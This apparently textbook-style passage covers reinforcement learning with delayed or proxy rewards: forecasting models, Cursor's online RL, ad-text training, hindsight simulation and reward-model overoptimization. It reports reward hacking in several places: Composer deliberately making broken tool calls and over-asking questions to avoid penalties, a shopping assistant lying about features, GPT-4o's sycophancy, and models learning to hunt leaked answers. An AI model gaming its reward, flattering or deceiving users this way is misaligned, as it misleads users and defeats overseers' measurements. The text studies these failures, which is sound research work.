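where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

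q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is zero when p equals q. Lower scores are better, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and forecasting 100% gives 0.30. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

The training method can still undermine a good reward. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the 70% question and answers 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. GRPO, the method described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the average result for each forecast if the event happens 70% of the time. A positive number means training makes the model more likely to give that forecast.

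| Forecast | Without dividing | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the four rewards makes the most overconfident forecast gain the most, instead of the correct one. When the event happens, the rewards are close together, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the benefit of forecasting 90%. When it doesn't happen, the rewards are far apart, so the division shrinks the penalty.

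Turtel, Franklin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025). With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut this to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes switched into Chinese mid-sentence or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for both, and got their best results with ReMax, a related method that subtracts a predicted reward and doesn't divide.

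### Results on resolved questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a language model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 program-generated ones. The model received each question with news headlines from before a chosen date, gave a probability and got its reward. They tested it on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

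| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes clearly helped, although some of the trained model's lead over o1 came from combining seven forecasts. The market still forecast much better than any of the models. But in a simulation that bought one share on each question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39, so the trained model's forecasts seem to have contained some information that the market price lacked.

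In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a different reward, the log score, which is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. A 99% forecast for something that doesn't happen earns −4.6 under the log score and −0.98 under the Brier score. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. A second, fixed model with access to later news determined how each event had turned out, and the researchers discarded the questions it couldn't resolve with confidence.

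On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.217 to 0.104. A model seven times larger, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. The trained model's initial score was poor, since answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Much of the gain in both studies is in calibration, which an engineer might get more easily by taking the model's forecasts from before outcome training and recalibrating them against past results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for comparing the two methods with the same data and computing budget. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much these models have learned about the world rather than about their own overconfidence.

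### Replaying the past

All these experiments use past events whose outcomes are already known, so a developer can train on years of questions in days. Turtel and colleagues still trained on the questions in date order and used each one only once. Models trained on the same questions again overfitted badly, in effect memorizing what had happened.

Replay is valid only if the model has no access to the answer, which can leak in several ways. One is through the model's training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on later data may recall the reported result, so its score is a poor measure of its ability to forecast. *Future-as-Label* avoided this by using only events that resolved after the model's training data ended.

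Search tools can also leak later information to a model. A search engine may give a page the wrong date, or the page may have changed since that date. Even when the dates are correct, the selection of results can hint at what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search restricted to dates before January 6, 2021, which returned an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College that was relevant to the query only because of what happened on that day. Telling a model to ignore later events is not enough to prevent leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found substantial leakage with both standard prompting and unfiltered search.

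The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in March, and one of them is whether a minister will resign before December. The answer must be yes, because the question could not resolve to no until December. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

Leakage does more damage in training than in testing, where it inflates the score. During training, the attempts that find the leaked answer get the highest rewards, so the model learns to look for leaks. Many developers have avoided this risk by choosing the model's reading material in advance, but a model trained this way never learns to do its own research. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses an offline collection of news. The forecasting company Mantic also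 gathered the research beforehand, as described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, and its researchers named searching during training as the natural next step.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model with 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model could search the web, open pages and retrieve economic data, and three filters were meant to keep it from seeing information from after the cutoff. The first blocked prediction markets, the second removed results and sentences dated after the cutoff, and the third used another language model to judge each remaining result. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions that the model answered from 79% to nearly 100%. The model also learned to search less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8.

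Its Brier score on 265 new questions was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and three other commercial models. Afifi and colleagues present this as a win at about 5% of the cost, but answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than all five models. The researchers had made the questions hard by excluding those on which the market was nearly certain, yet the market price still scored 0.189. The filters may partly explain why the model did worse than the market. In one published example, the model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two pages the model tried to open, and the model relied instead on evidence from the 2024 election campaign.

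### FutureWorld waits a day

No answer can leak if the event hasn't happened yet. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that forecasts real events, waits for them and then learns from the results. It runs in a daily cycle:

1. The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. It filters out unsuitable questions and keeps 500, spread across subjects.
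2. At 20:00, the model makes four attempts at each question. It has to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores the whole attempt, including the searches, without a reward.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened.
4. It calculates −(p − y)² for each stored attempt and fills in the missing reward.
5. It updates the model with GRPO. The update adjusts the model's own searches and reasoning, but skips the text of the search results, which the model didn't write.

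Han and colleagues ran the cycle for eight days with three small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each day's versions of the models the same 500 questions on the same day, so that easier news on some days couldn't explain the differences. Accuracy generally rose from version to version, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on a separate set of questions with multiple-choice and numerical answers, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

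The experiment shows that a model can learn from rewards that arrive a day late. It doesn't show that training on live outcomes works better than training on replayed ones, because Han and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones and GPT-5.4. The models could also look up odds on prediction markets. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the market price worsened scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect they measured. Some of FutureWorld's improvement could come from learning to find the odds.

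FutureWorld limits delay mainly by asking only about events that should resolve the next day, so the model gets no practice in forecasting events a year away. Even then, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer by the following evening, and the system dropped them. At that rate, about 320 of the 500 questions remain. Dropping questions avoids immature labels, but the remaining ones may not be typical. Questions about postponed events are especially likely to be dropped, so the model could learn to overestimate how often events happen on schedule. For its public benchmark, FutureWorld waits two days and gets more answers. Doing the same in training would mean dropping fewer questions, but the stored attempts would be older when the model trains on them.

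### Stored attempts go out of date

The age of an attempt matters because of how these methods learn. They estimate how a small change to the model would affect its average reward, using

gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(a | x)],

where π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt x. The average has to run over answers from the current model. Data from the current model is called on-policy. After an update, the stored answers come from a model that no longer exists, so they are off-policy, and they overrepresent whatever the old model liked to do.

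Importance weighting, used earlier for late sales, can correct this too. It weights each stored answer by its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose a model that writes sales emails used to propose a phone call in 10% of them and now does so in 50%. Each stored email that proposes a call then counts five times, and each of the others counts 0.56 times. The corrected estimate is right on average, but a tenth of the emails now carry half of the total weight.

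Long texts make the problem much worse, because the ratios for each token (a word or part of a word) multiply. If the new model is 1% more likely to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole text is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Methods such as GRPO therefore limit the ratios. In the settings used by Turtel and colleagues, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once the new model is 20% more likely to produce it than the version that wrote it. This keeps training stable, but a changed model can learn only a little from an old attempt. Weighting old attempts also can't provide outcomes for things the old model never tried.

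In FutureWorld's schedule, each batch of attempts is one update old when its rewards arrive, which is probably harmless. A company that released a new version of its model every five hours and learned about sales after 60 days would be training on attempts from 288 versions ago. It could update less often, but then it would adapt more slowly. Models that only predict outcomes have less of this problem, because a click from two months ago is still a valid example of whether such clicks lead to sales, whichever model placed the bid.

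### Cursor learns within hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, keeps its data on-policy by shortening the whole cycle. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

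0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Releasing a new version and collecting the reactions to it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so people accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer.

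Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests the new version before releasing it. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't report the sample sizes or how long an edit had to stay in the codebase to count. Still, whether an edit stays in the code is a closer measure of what programmers want than whether they accept it.

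Composer also learned to exploit the reward twice. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The model began to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success. Trying earns an average of −0.6, while a broken call avoids the penalty because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Dropping unresolved questions is safer in FutureWorld, because a forecaster can't stop the event from resolving.

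The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by not editing. It started asking users clarifying questions whenever an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized.

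Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as models work alone for longer and users return only every few hours. They also expect it to be more informative, because users would be judging finished work. Cursor is adapting its training to this slower feedback, which will make it harder to keep the data on-policy.

### Clicks as a reward for ad text

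Meta trained a model on how well past ads had performed. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started from cases where advertisers had tried several texts for the same ad while keeping the image and the audience the same. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as the better one. From these pairs, the researchers trained a reward model, which gives each text a score r such that

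P(text A beats text B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

A text that scores one point higher than another should beat it 73% of the time. The reward model can score a new text immediately, so the language model can train on text it has just generated without anyone having to see an ad. The language model learned to maximize the score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a penalty for length, without which its texts became too long.

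For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either the new model or an older one trained to imitate good ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with the new model and 3.1% with the older one, a relative increase of 6.7%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the gain could be very small. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests that they liked its texts.

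Clicks are still a proxy for purchases, which Jiang and colleagues call the true goal. They say they used clicks because purchases are too rare and noisy. They describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they didn't measure that return. In the Meta experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues, choosing an ad's audience by clicks instead of purchases considerably raised the cost of acquiring new customers. An ad text could also raise that cost by attracting curious people who don't buy. The model also learned from a single batch of old ads and never from the results of its own texts, so the experiment tested one round of correction rather than a continuing loop.

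### Predicting the reward a week ahead

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tried to include a later outcome in training. In *DMRL*, a language model edits a document of instructions for managing ads. A second, fixed model reads the document and adjusts the advertising system. Kuaishou A/B tests each edit, and a separate predictor uses the first day's results to estimate the effect after seven days. The predictor draws on about 12 million past user records and allows for differences between groups of users. The editing model's reward combines the seven-day estimate with a comparison to the control group and a penalty for large edits.

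The full system raised a seven-day measure of economic value by 0.052%. Training the editing model with ordinary GRPO raised time spent in the app by 0.051% on the first day but lowered it by 0.097% over seven days, and economic value fell by 0.069%. Training the predictor and the editing model together lowered economic value by 0.039%. The researchers suggest that this made the predictor rely too much on short-term signals, so they now finish training it before the editing begins.

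These differences are tiny, and the full system's gain varied between 0.021% and 0.064% in tests at different times, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The reversal under ordinary GRPO is more informative, because it shows that a model can improve first-day results while worsening results over the full week.

### Judging advice in hindsight

A developer who can't wait for an outcome can simulate it. Liang and colleagues did this for a shopping assistant, using a method called hindsight simulation. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy, and another model then works out the consequences, such as whether the television has the features the customer needed. A rater sees these consequences before choosing the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each type of advice, using a language model as both the customer and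 the rater.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the assistant falsely claims that one of the shop's televisions has it, the customer leaves happy and gives a high rating, whereas the truth would disappoint them. Training on immediate ratings therefore teaches the assistant to lie, and one model trained this way did make this false claim. The honest answer is better in hindsight, because a customer who was lied to has the wrong television, while one who was told the truth has lost nothing.

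The simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. A customer's immediate rating depends on what they expect to happen, which the assistant can change. The simulated consequence comes from a model that isn't given the assistant's sales talk. It may still be wrong, but the assistant can't bias it in its own favour and so gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Liang and colleagues scored how much the 200 people in their experiment benefited. A person scored −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with more for a price closer to that of the cheapest suitable one. The assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, which is worse than if everyone had bought nothing. The assistant trained on ratings given in hindsight averaged 0.43. It also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although it was trained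 only on shopping.

The shop was easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features, so finding the outcome mostly meant looking it up. There is no such table for someone who asks whether to change careers, and a simulated outcome would be one model's prediction of how another model's advice would turn out. If both models make the same errors, the simulated outcome will make those errors look correct.

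### Running a simulated business

In a fuller simulation, consequences can build up over months. Bansal and colleagues had language models do the buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning, the model reads the business records and its own notes, orders stock and decides whether to cover shortfalls with emergency purchases, which cost about two and a half times the wholesale price. Leaving a restaurant's order incomplete saves money that day, but the restaurant orders less in later weeks. In some runs, a previously reliable supplier starts delivering late three weeks into the simulation.

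Of the 16 models tested, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 in 90 days. GPT-6 Astra led with $7,749, while a scripted expert made $10,795. The models often identified the problem without acting on it. Across 323 runs where customers reacted to shortfalls, the model wrote down the link between incomplete deliveries and falling orders in 21.4%, and in only 3.7% it also protected all its customers within three days. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount.

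Bansal and colleagues then tried to improve an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, through training. Their first reward scored single decisions about restocking onions. As the reward rose, profit over the full 90 days fell. Products share delivery fees, storage space and cash, so an order that looks good for onions can hurt the other products. In some early prototypes, the warehouse had to refuse up to 306 cases of produce in a quarter.

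They switched to a reward based on the final profit. The simulator can return to any morning of an earlier run, so they took mornings between day 60 and day 85 from runs by stronger models and had Qwen finish the quarter four times from each. A continuation earned 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. Continuations from the same morning shared the same past and the same future random events, so the difference in profit came from the decisions made after that morning. A real company can't make this comparison because it can't rerun the same month with different decisions.

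The researchers also tried using profit in dollars as the reward, but crashes distorted it. A run that ended in a technical error counted as a loss of about $65,000. If one continuation crashed and the other three each lost $20,000, each of those three scored $15,000 above the average of the other continuations, so training reinforced poor decisions. The pass mark prevented this, but gave no signal when all four continuations passed or all failed, which happened for 8 of the 16 starting points.

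On a business the model had never seen, the trained version lost an average of $4,495 and the untrained version lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. The model's behaviour changed more clearly, as it withdrew its protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8 and lost more than $10,000 in 1 of 12 quarters instead of 3.

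Protecting customers was expensive because the model kept too little stock. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and about 90% of that spending came when it could have bought from ordinary wholesalers on credit. Training had started no earlier than day 60, so it never covered the model's stocking decisions in the first two months. Bansal and colleagues propose starting from days 12 to 59 next. The reward would then reflect more of those early decisions, but up to 11 weeks would pass between a decision and the final profit.

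## Why does a corrected proxy go wrong again?

Engineers fit a correction on the outcomes of actions that the old policy chose. The corrected system then chooses different actions, for which the correction may be wrong. Optimization makes this worse by favouring actions whose value the correction overestimates.

### A correction that works until the policy changes

Suppose a company advertises accounting software on three kinds of website. A sale takes 60 days, but the company knows at once whether a visitor has spent more than five minutes on the pricing page. In its records of 10,000 clicks, one in ten long visits led to a sale and no short visit did. So the company tells the bidding system to count each long visit as 0.1 sales.

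| | Business search | Trade news | Student forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks under the old policy | 8,000 | 1,990 | 10 |
| Long visits per click | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Predicted sales per click | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| True sales per click | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The students read the pricing page for their coursework and never buy, but the records contain no clear warning of this. On the old data, the correction predicts 220 sales, which is what the company made. The ten clicks from the forum gave six long visits and no sales, but six ordinary long visits would also produce no sales about half the time.

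The corrected system now bids for clicks from the forum. If 8,000 of the next 10,000 clicks come from there and 1,000 from each of the other two, long visits rise from 2,203 to 5,300 and predicted sales rise to 530, but actual sales fall to 50. The share of clicks for which the correction is wrong rises from 0.1% to 80%. The policy itself has violated the comparability assumption behind the surrogate index by changing where the clicks come from.

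After 60 days, the company can see that the forum produces no sales and set the value of its long visits to zero. The system will then move to the website that looks next best, which may be another with many long visits and hardly any recorded outcomes.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

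They did this in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

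With d = √KL, the large model's score relative to the starting policy followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d).

α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, reached by choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the true score would gain 1. Choosing from 22,000 answers would raise the proxy score further but cut the true gain to 0.75. The researchers found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it still held with 60,000.

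They attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its true score peaked at about the same distance.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also reports that overoptimization often sets in when training continues against a fixed reward model.

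The 2022 formula also predicts what a team would gain by training a new reward model along the way. If the policy covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by

β × d × ln k.

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69 × βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29 × βd. The prediction assumes each new reward model is as good for its stage as the first one was for its own. Retraining does not reduce losses from random noise in the proxy, which the α term already includes.

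### Four rounds of new labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this kind of retraining in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a larger reward model with 7 billion took the place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the larger model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They ran almost every variant eight times with different random seeds.

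After one round, the true score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even beyond that point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, roughly as the formula predicts, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The best variant trained each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. Training on a same-sized sample from all rounds was only slightly better than training on the newest labels alone, so keeping old labels seems to help mainly by adding more data. Averaging several reward models helped little with the smaller models, but with the larger ones it came close to the best variant by round four.

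The starting policy for each round also mattered, and the safest choice was to retrain the original policy with the new reward model. When training continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average true score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a point between the old and new policies led to steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. A team that has replaced only a faulty reward model may therefore still have a faulty policy, and it needs an earlier version of the policy to return to.

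The stand-in for human judgment returned results immediately and used the same criteria throughout. If sales take 60 days, four rounds would last at least eight months. By then, customers might want something else, and the oldest labels could do more harm than good.

### Keeping the policy close to its data

A team can also limit how far the policy moves between refreshes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) analyses proxies that correlate with the true reward under an existing policy. One example is average speed in a traffic simulator, which is a good proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives like a human. Self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

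The researchers prove a lower bound on the true gain. If c is the correlation under the old policy, and gains are in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) × [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (new frequency / old frequency) over the new policy's choices, minus 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

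This suggests limiting χ² instead of KL, which is the usual choice in language model training. In the accounting software example, raising the trade news sites to 80% of clicks, at the expense of search, gives a KL of 0.8 and a χ² of 2.3. The move to the forum gives a KL of 5.1 and a χ² of 639. The forum's KL is about six times that of trade news, while its χ² is almost 300 times as large. A χ² limit can therefore allow a large shift to websites with plenty of sales data and still block one that relies on ten clicks.

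The researchers also propose comparing policies by the situations they lead to, as well as by their actions. In a diabetes simulator, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took almost the same actions as the old one, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs in the four realistic environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

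| | Old policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In every case, optimizing the proxy without a limit did much worse than keeping the old policy, while optimizing it with the χ² limit did better. For the language model, however, the χ² limit's lead over the KL limit is smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers tried several strengths for each limit and reported the one with the best true reward, a choice that a team would need real outcomes to make.

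A limit also rules out good policies that are far from the old one. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true reward reached −2.65, while no policy trained with a limit scored better than −10.24. A limit doesn't make a given distance safer, either. The OpenAI researchers found that policies trained with and without a KL penalty had the same true score at the same KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early.

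Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about far more capable systems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a system that is good enough at maximizing a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Their model assumes the system can find the best-scoring policy in its environment, which advertising and recommender systems probably can't do.

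### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This made sense on past data because, as OpenAI explains, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company's main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened that signal's influence. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The ratings may have been a good guide to quality only while the main reward kept flattery rare, because flattery is otherwise an easy way to earn a thumbs-up. OpenAI's account gives no measurements that would test this.

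| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Experts trying the model by hand | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

Sycophancy was not on the experts' list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

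The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. The sycophancy tests cover a known fault, but testers' judgment is more likely to help with the next unknown one because it doesn't depend on having chosen the right metric in advance.

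### High ratings and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, with signs of regret. The researchers used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Examples are confirming a conspiracy theory, declaring a partner "toxic", or writing an entire breakup message for the user to send.

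Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a thumbs-up more often than average. When there were also signs that users had acted or made judgments against their own values, often with expressions of regret, thumbs-up were much rarer than average. When there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, thumbs-up were still more common than average.

Asking people again later would correct only some of the ratings. People can report that they regret sending a message, but they have no reason to complain about a false story they still believe.

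The study compares different conversations and doesn't follow one person's opinion over time. It also counts regret only if it appeared in the same conversation, so it misses anyone who never came back to mention it. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in only about 1 in 1,300.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers of this kind, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best one. This barely changed the share of harmful answers. Picking the best of 32 answers is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of 2.5, so we can't tell from this test what a full training run would do.

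### Proxy or final result for research agents

When a final result is available, one option is to train on it and ignore the proxy. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) compared training on the final result with training on the proxy for AI agents that do research. In their system, one model decides what to investigate next and another carries out the work. During a project, the agent can check its progress with a quick proxy test. A separate final evaluation, which the agent can't see while it works, scores what it submits.

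The researchers trained the deciding model with one of two rewards. The proxy reward was given for each improvement in the best proxy score so far. The final reward was 1 if the submission passed the final evaluation and 0 otherwise. Each training run had only 100 projects. The table shows the results of the full training method, all measured by the final evaluation.

| | Untrained | Trained on final result | Trained on proxy |
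|---|---|---|---|
| Finding formulas, tasks solved out of 100 | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Discovering physical laws, out of 100 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Reconstructing causal networks, out of 100 | 76 | 56 | 48 |
| Improving neural networks, wins over untrained in 100 pairs | – | 49 | 58 |

Samanta and colleagues compared the proxy with the final reward using three training methods in four fields, and neither reward was clearly better. The proxy did better in 4 of the 12 comparisons, worse in 6, and tied in 2. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance. The proxy may make up for its errors by giving feedback after every investigation, while the final reward gives only one yes or no for a whole project. In causal networks, the proxy did worse with all three methods, so the mismatch may matter more there.

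A single model trained on proxies from the other three fields did better than the untrained model in all four. It solved 84 of the causal network tasks, although its decision-making had not been trained on them. Samanta and colleagues still found cases where a better proxy score came with a worse real result, such as a more complicated formula that fitted the proxy data better but predicted worse outside the range of that data. They caution that their results do not establish when training on a proxy will improve the final result, or how well it would work with a badly misaligned proxy.

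### How often to refresh the correction

A refresh has to arrive before the policy has moved too far from the data behind the correction. Suppose outcomes take D weeks and the team refits the correction every F weeks. Just after a refresh, the newest complete outcomes come from actions taken D weeks ago. Just before the next one, they come from D + F weeks ago. If the policy moves a distance v each week and the correction stays accurate up to a distance L, the team needs

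v × (D + F) ≤ L.

For example, suppose the software company's correction stays accurate until 24% of its budget has moved to different websites. If the system moves 2% a week, the limit is 12 weeks. Sales take 8.6 weeks, so the company has to refresh the correction at least every 3.4 weeks. If the system moves 3% a week, the limit is 8 weeks, which is shorter than the sales delay, so no refresh schedule would be fast enough. The company would have to shift its budget more slowly or find an earlier signal. Cursor could repair its rewards soon after its model began to exploit them because users usually react within an hour.

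The company can estimate L from how the correction's errors grew after earlier budget changes. It can also track the share of the budget that goes to websites with few recorded sales. In the example, this share rises from 0.1% to 80%, and the company can see the rise without waiting 60 days.

Refreshing too often is also a problem, because each correction then relies on few outcomes. With 10 sales a month, the standard error of a conversion rate is about 32% of the rate after a month and 63% after a week, so weekly corrections would mostly reflect chance. A year of sales lowers the error to 9%, but many of those sales come from policies the company no longer uses. One compromise is to keep the old outcomes but give them less weight.

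Random exploration collects outcomes for actions before the policy starts to favour them. If the company had bought 50 clicks from the student forum, it would have expected 30 long visits. With ordinary visitors, 30 long visits would produce no sales only 4% of the time, so seeing no sales would have been a strong warning. At the old average of 2.2 sales per 100 clicks, the company would have lost about one sale by buying those 50 clicks from the forum, while it lost 170 by moving to the forum. But it would have had to buy the clicks at least 60 days before the system could bid heavily on the forum. Exploring 40 websites this way would take 2,000 clicks, a fifth of the total, so a company has to choose which ones to explore.

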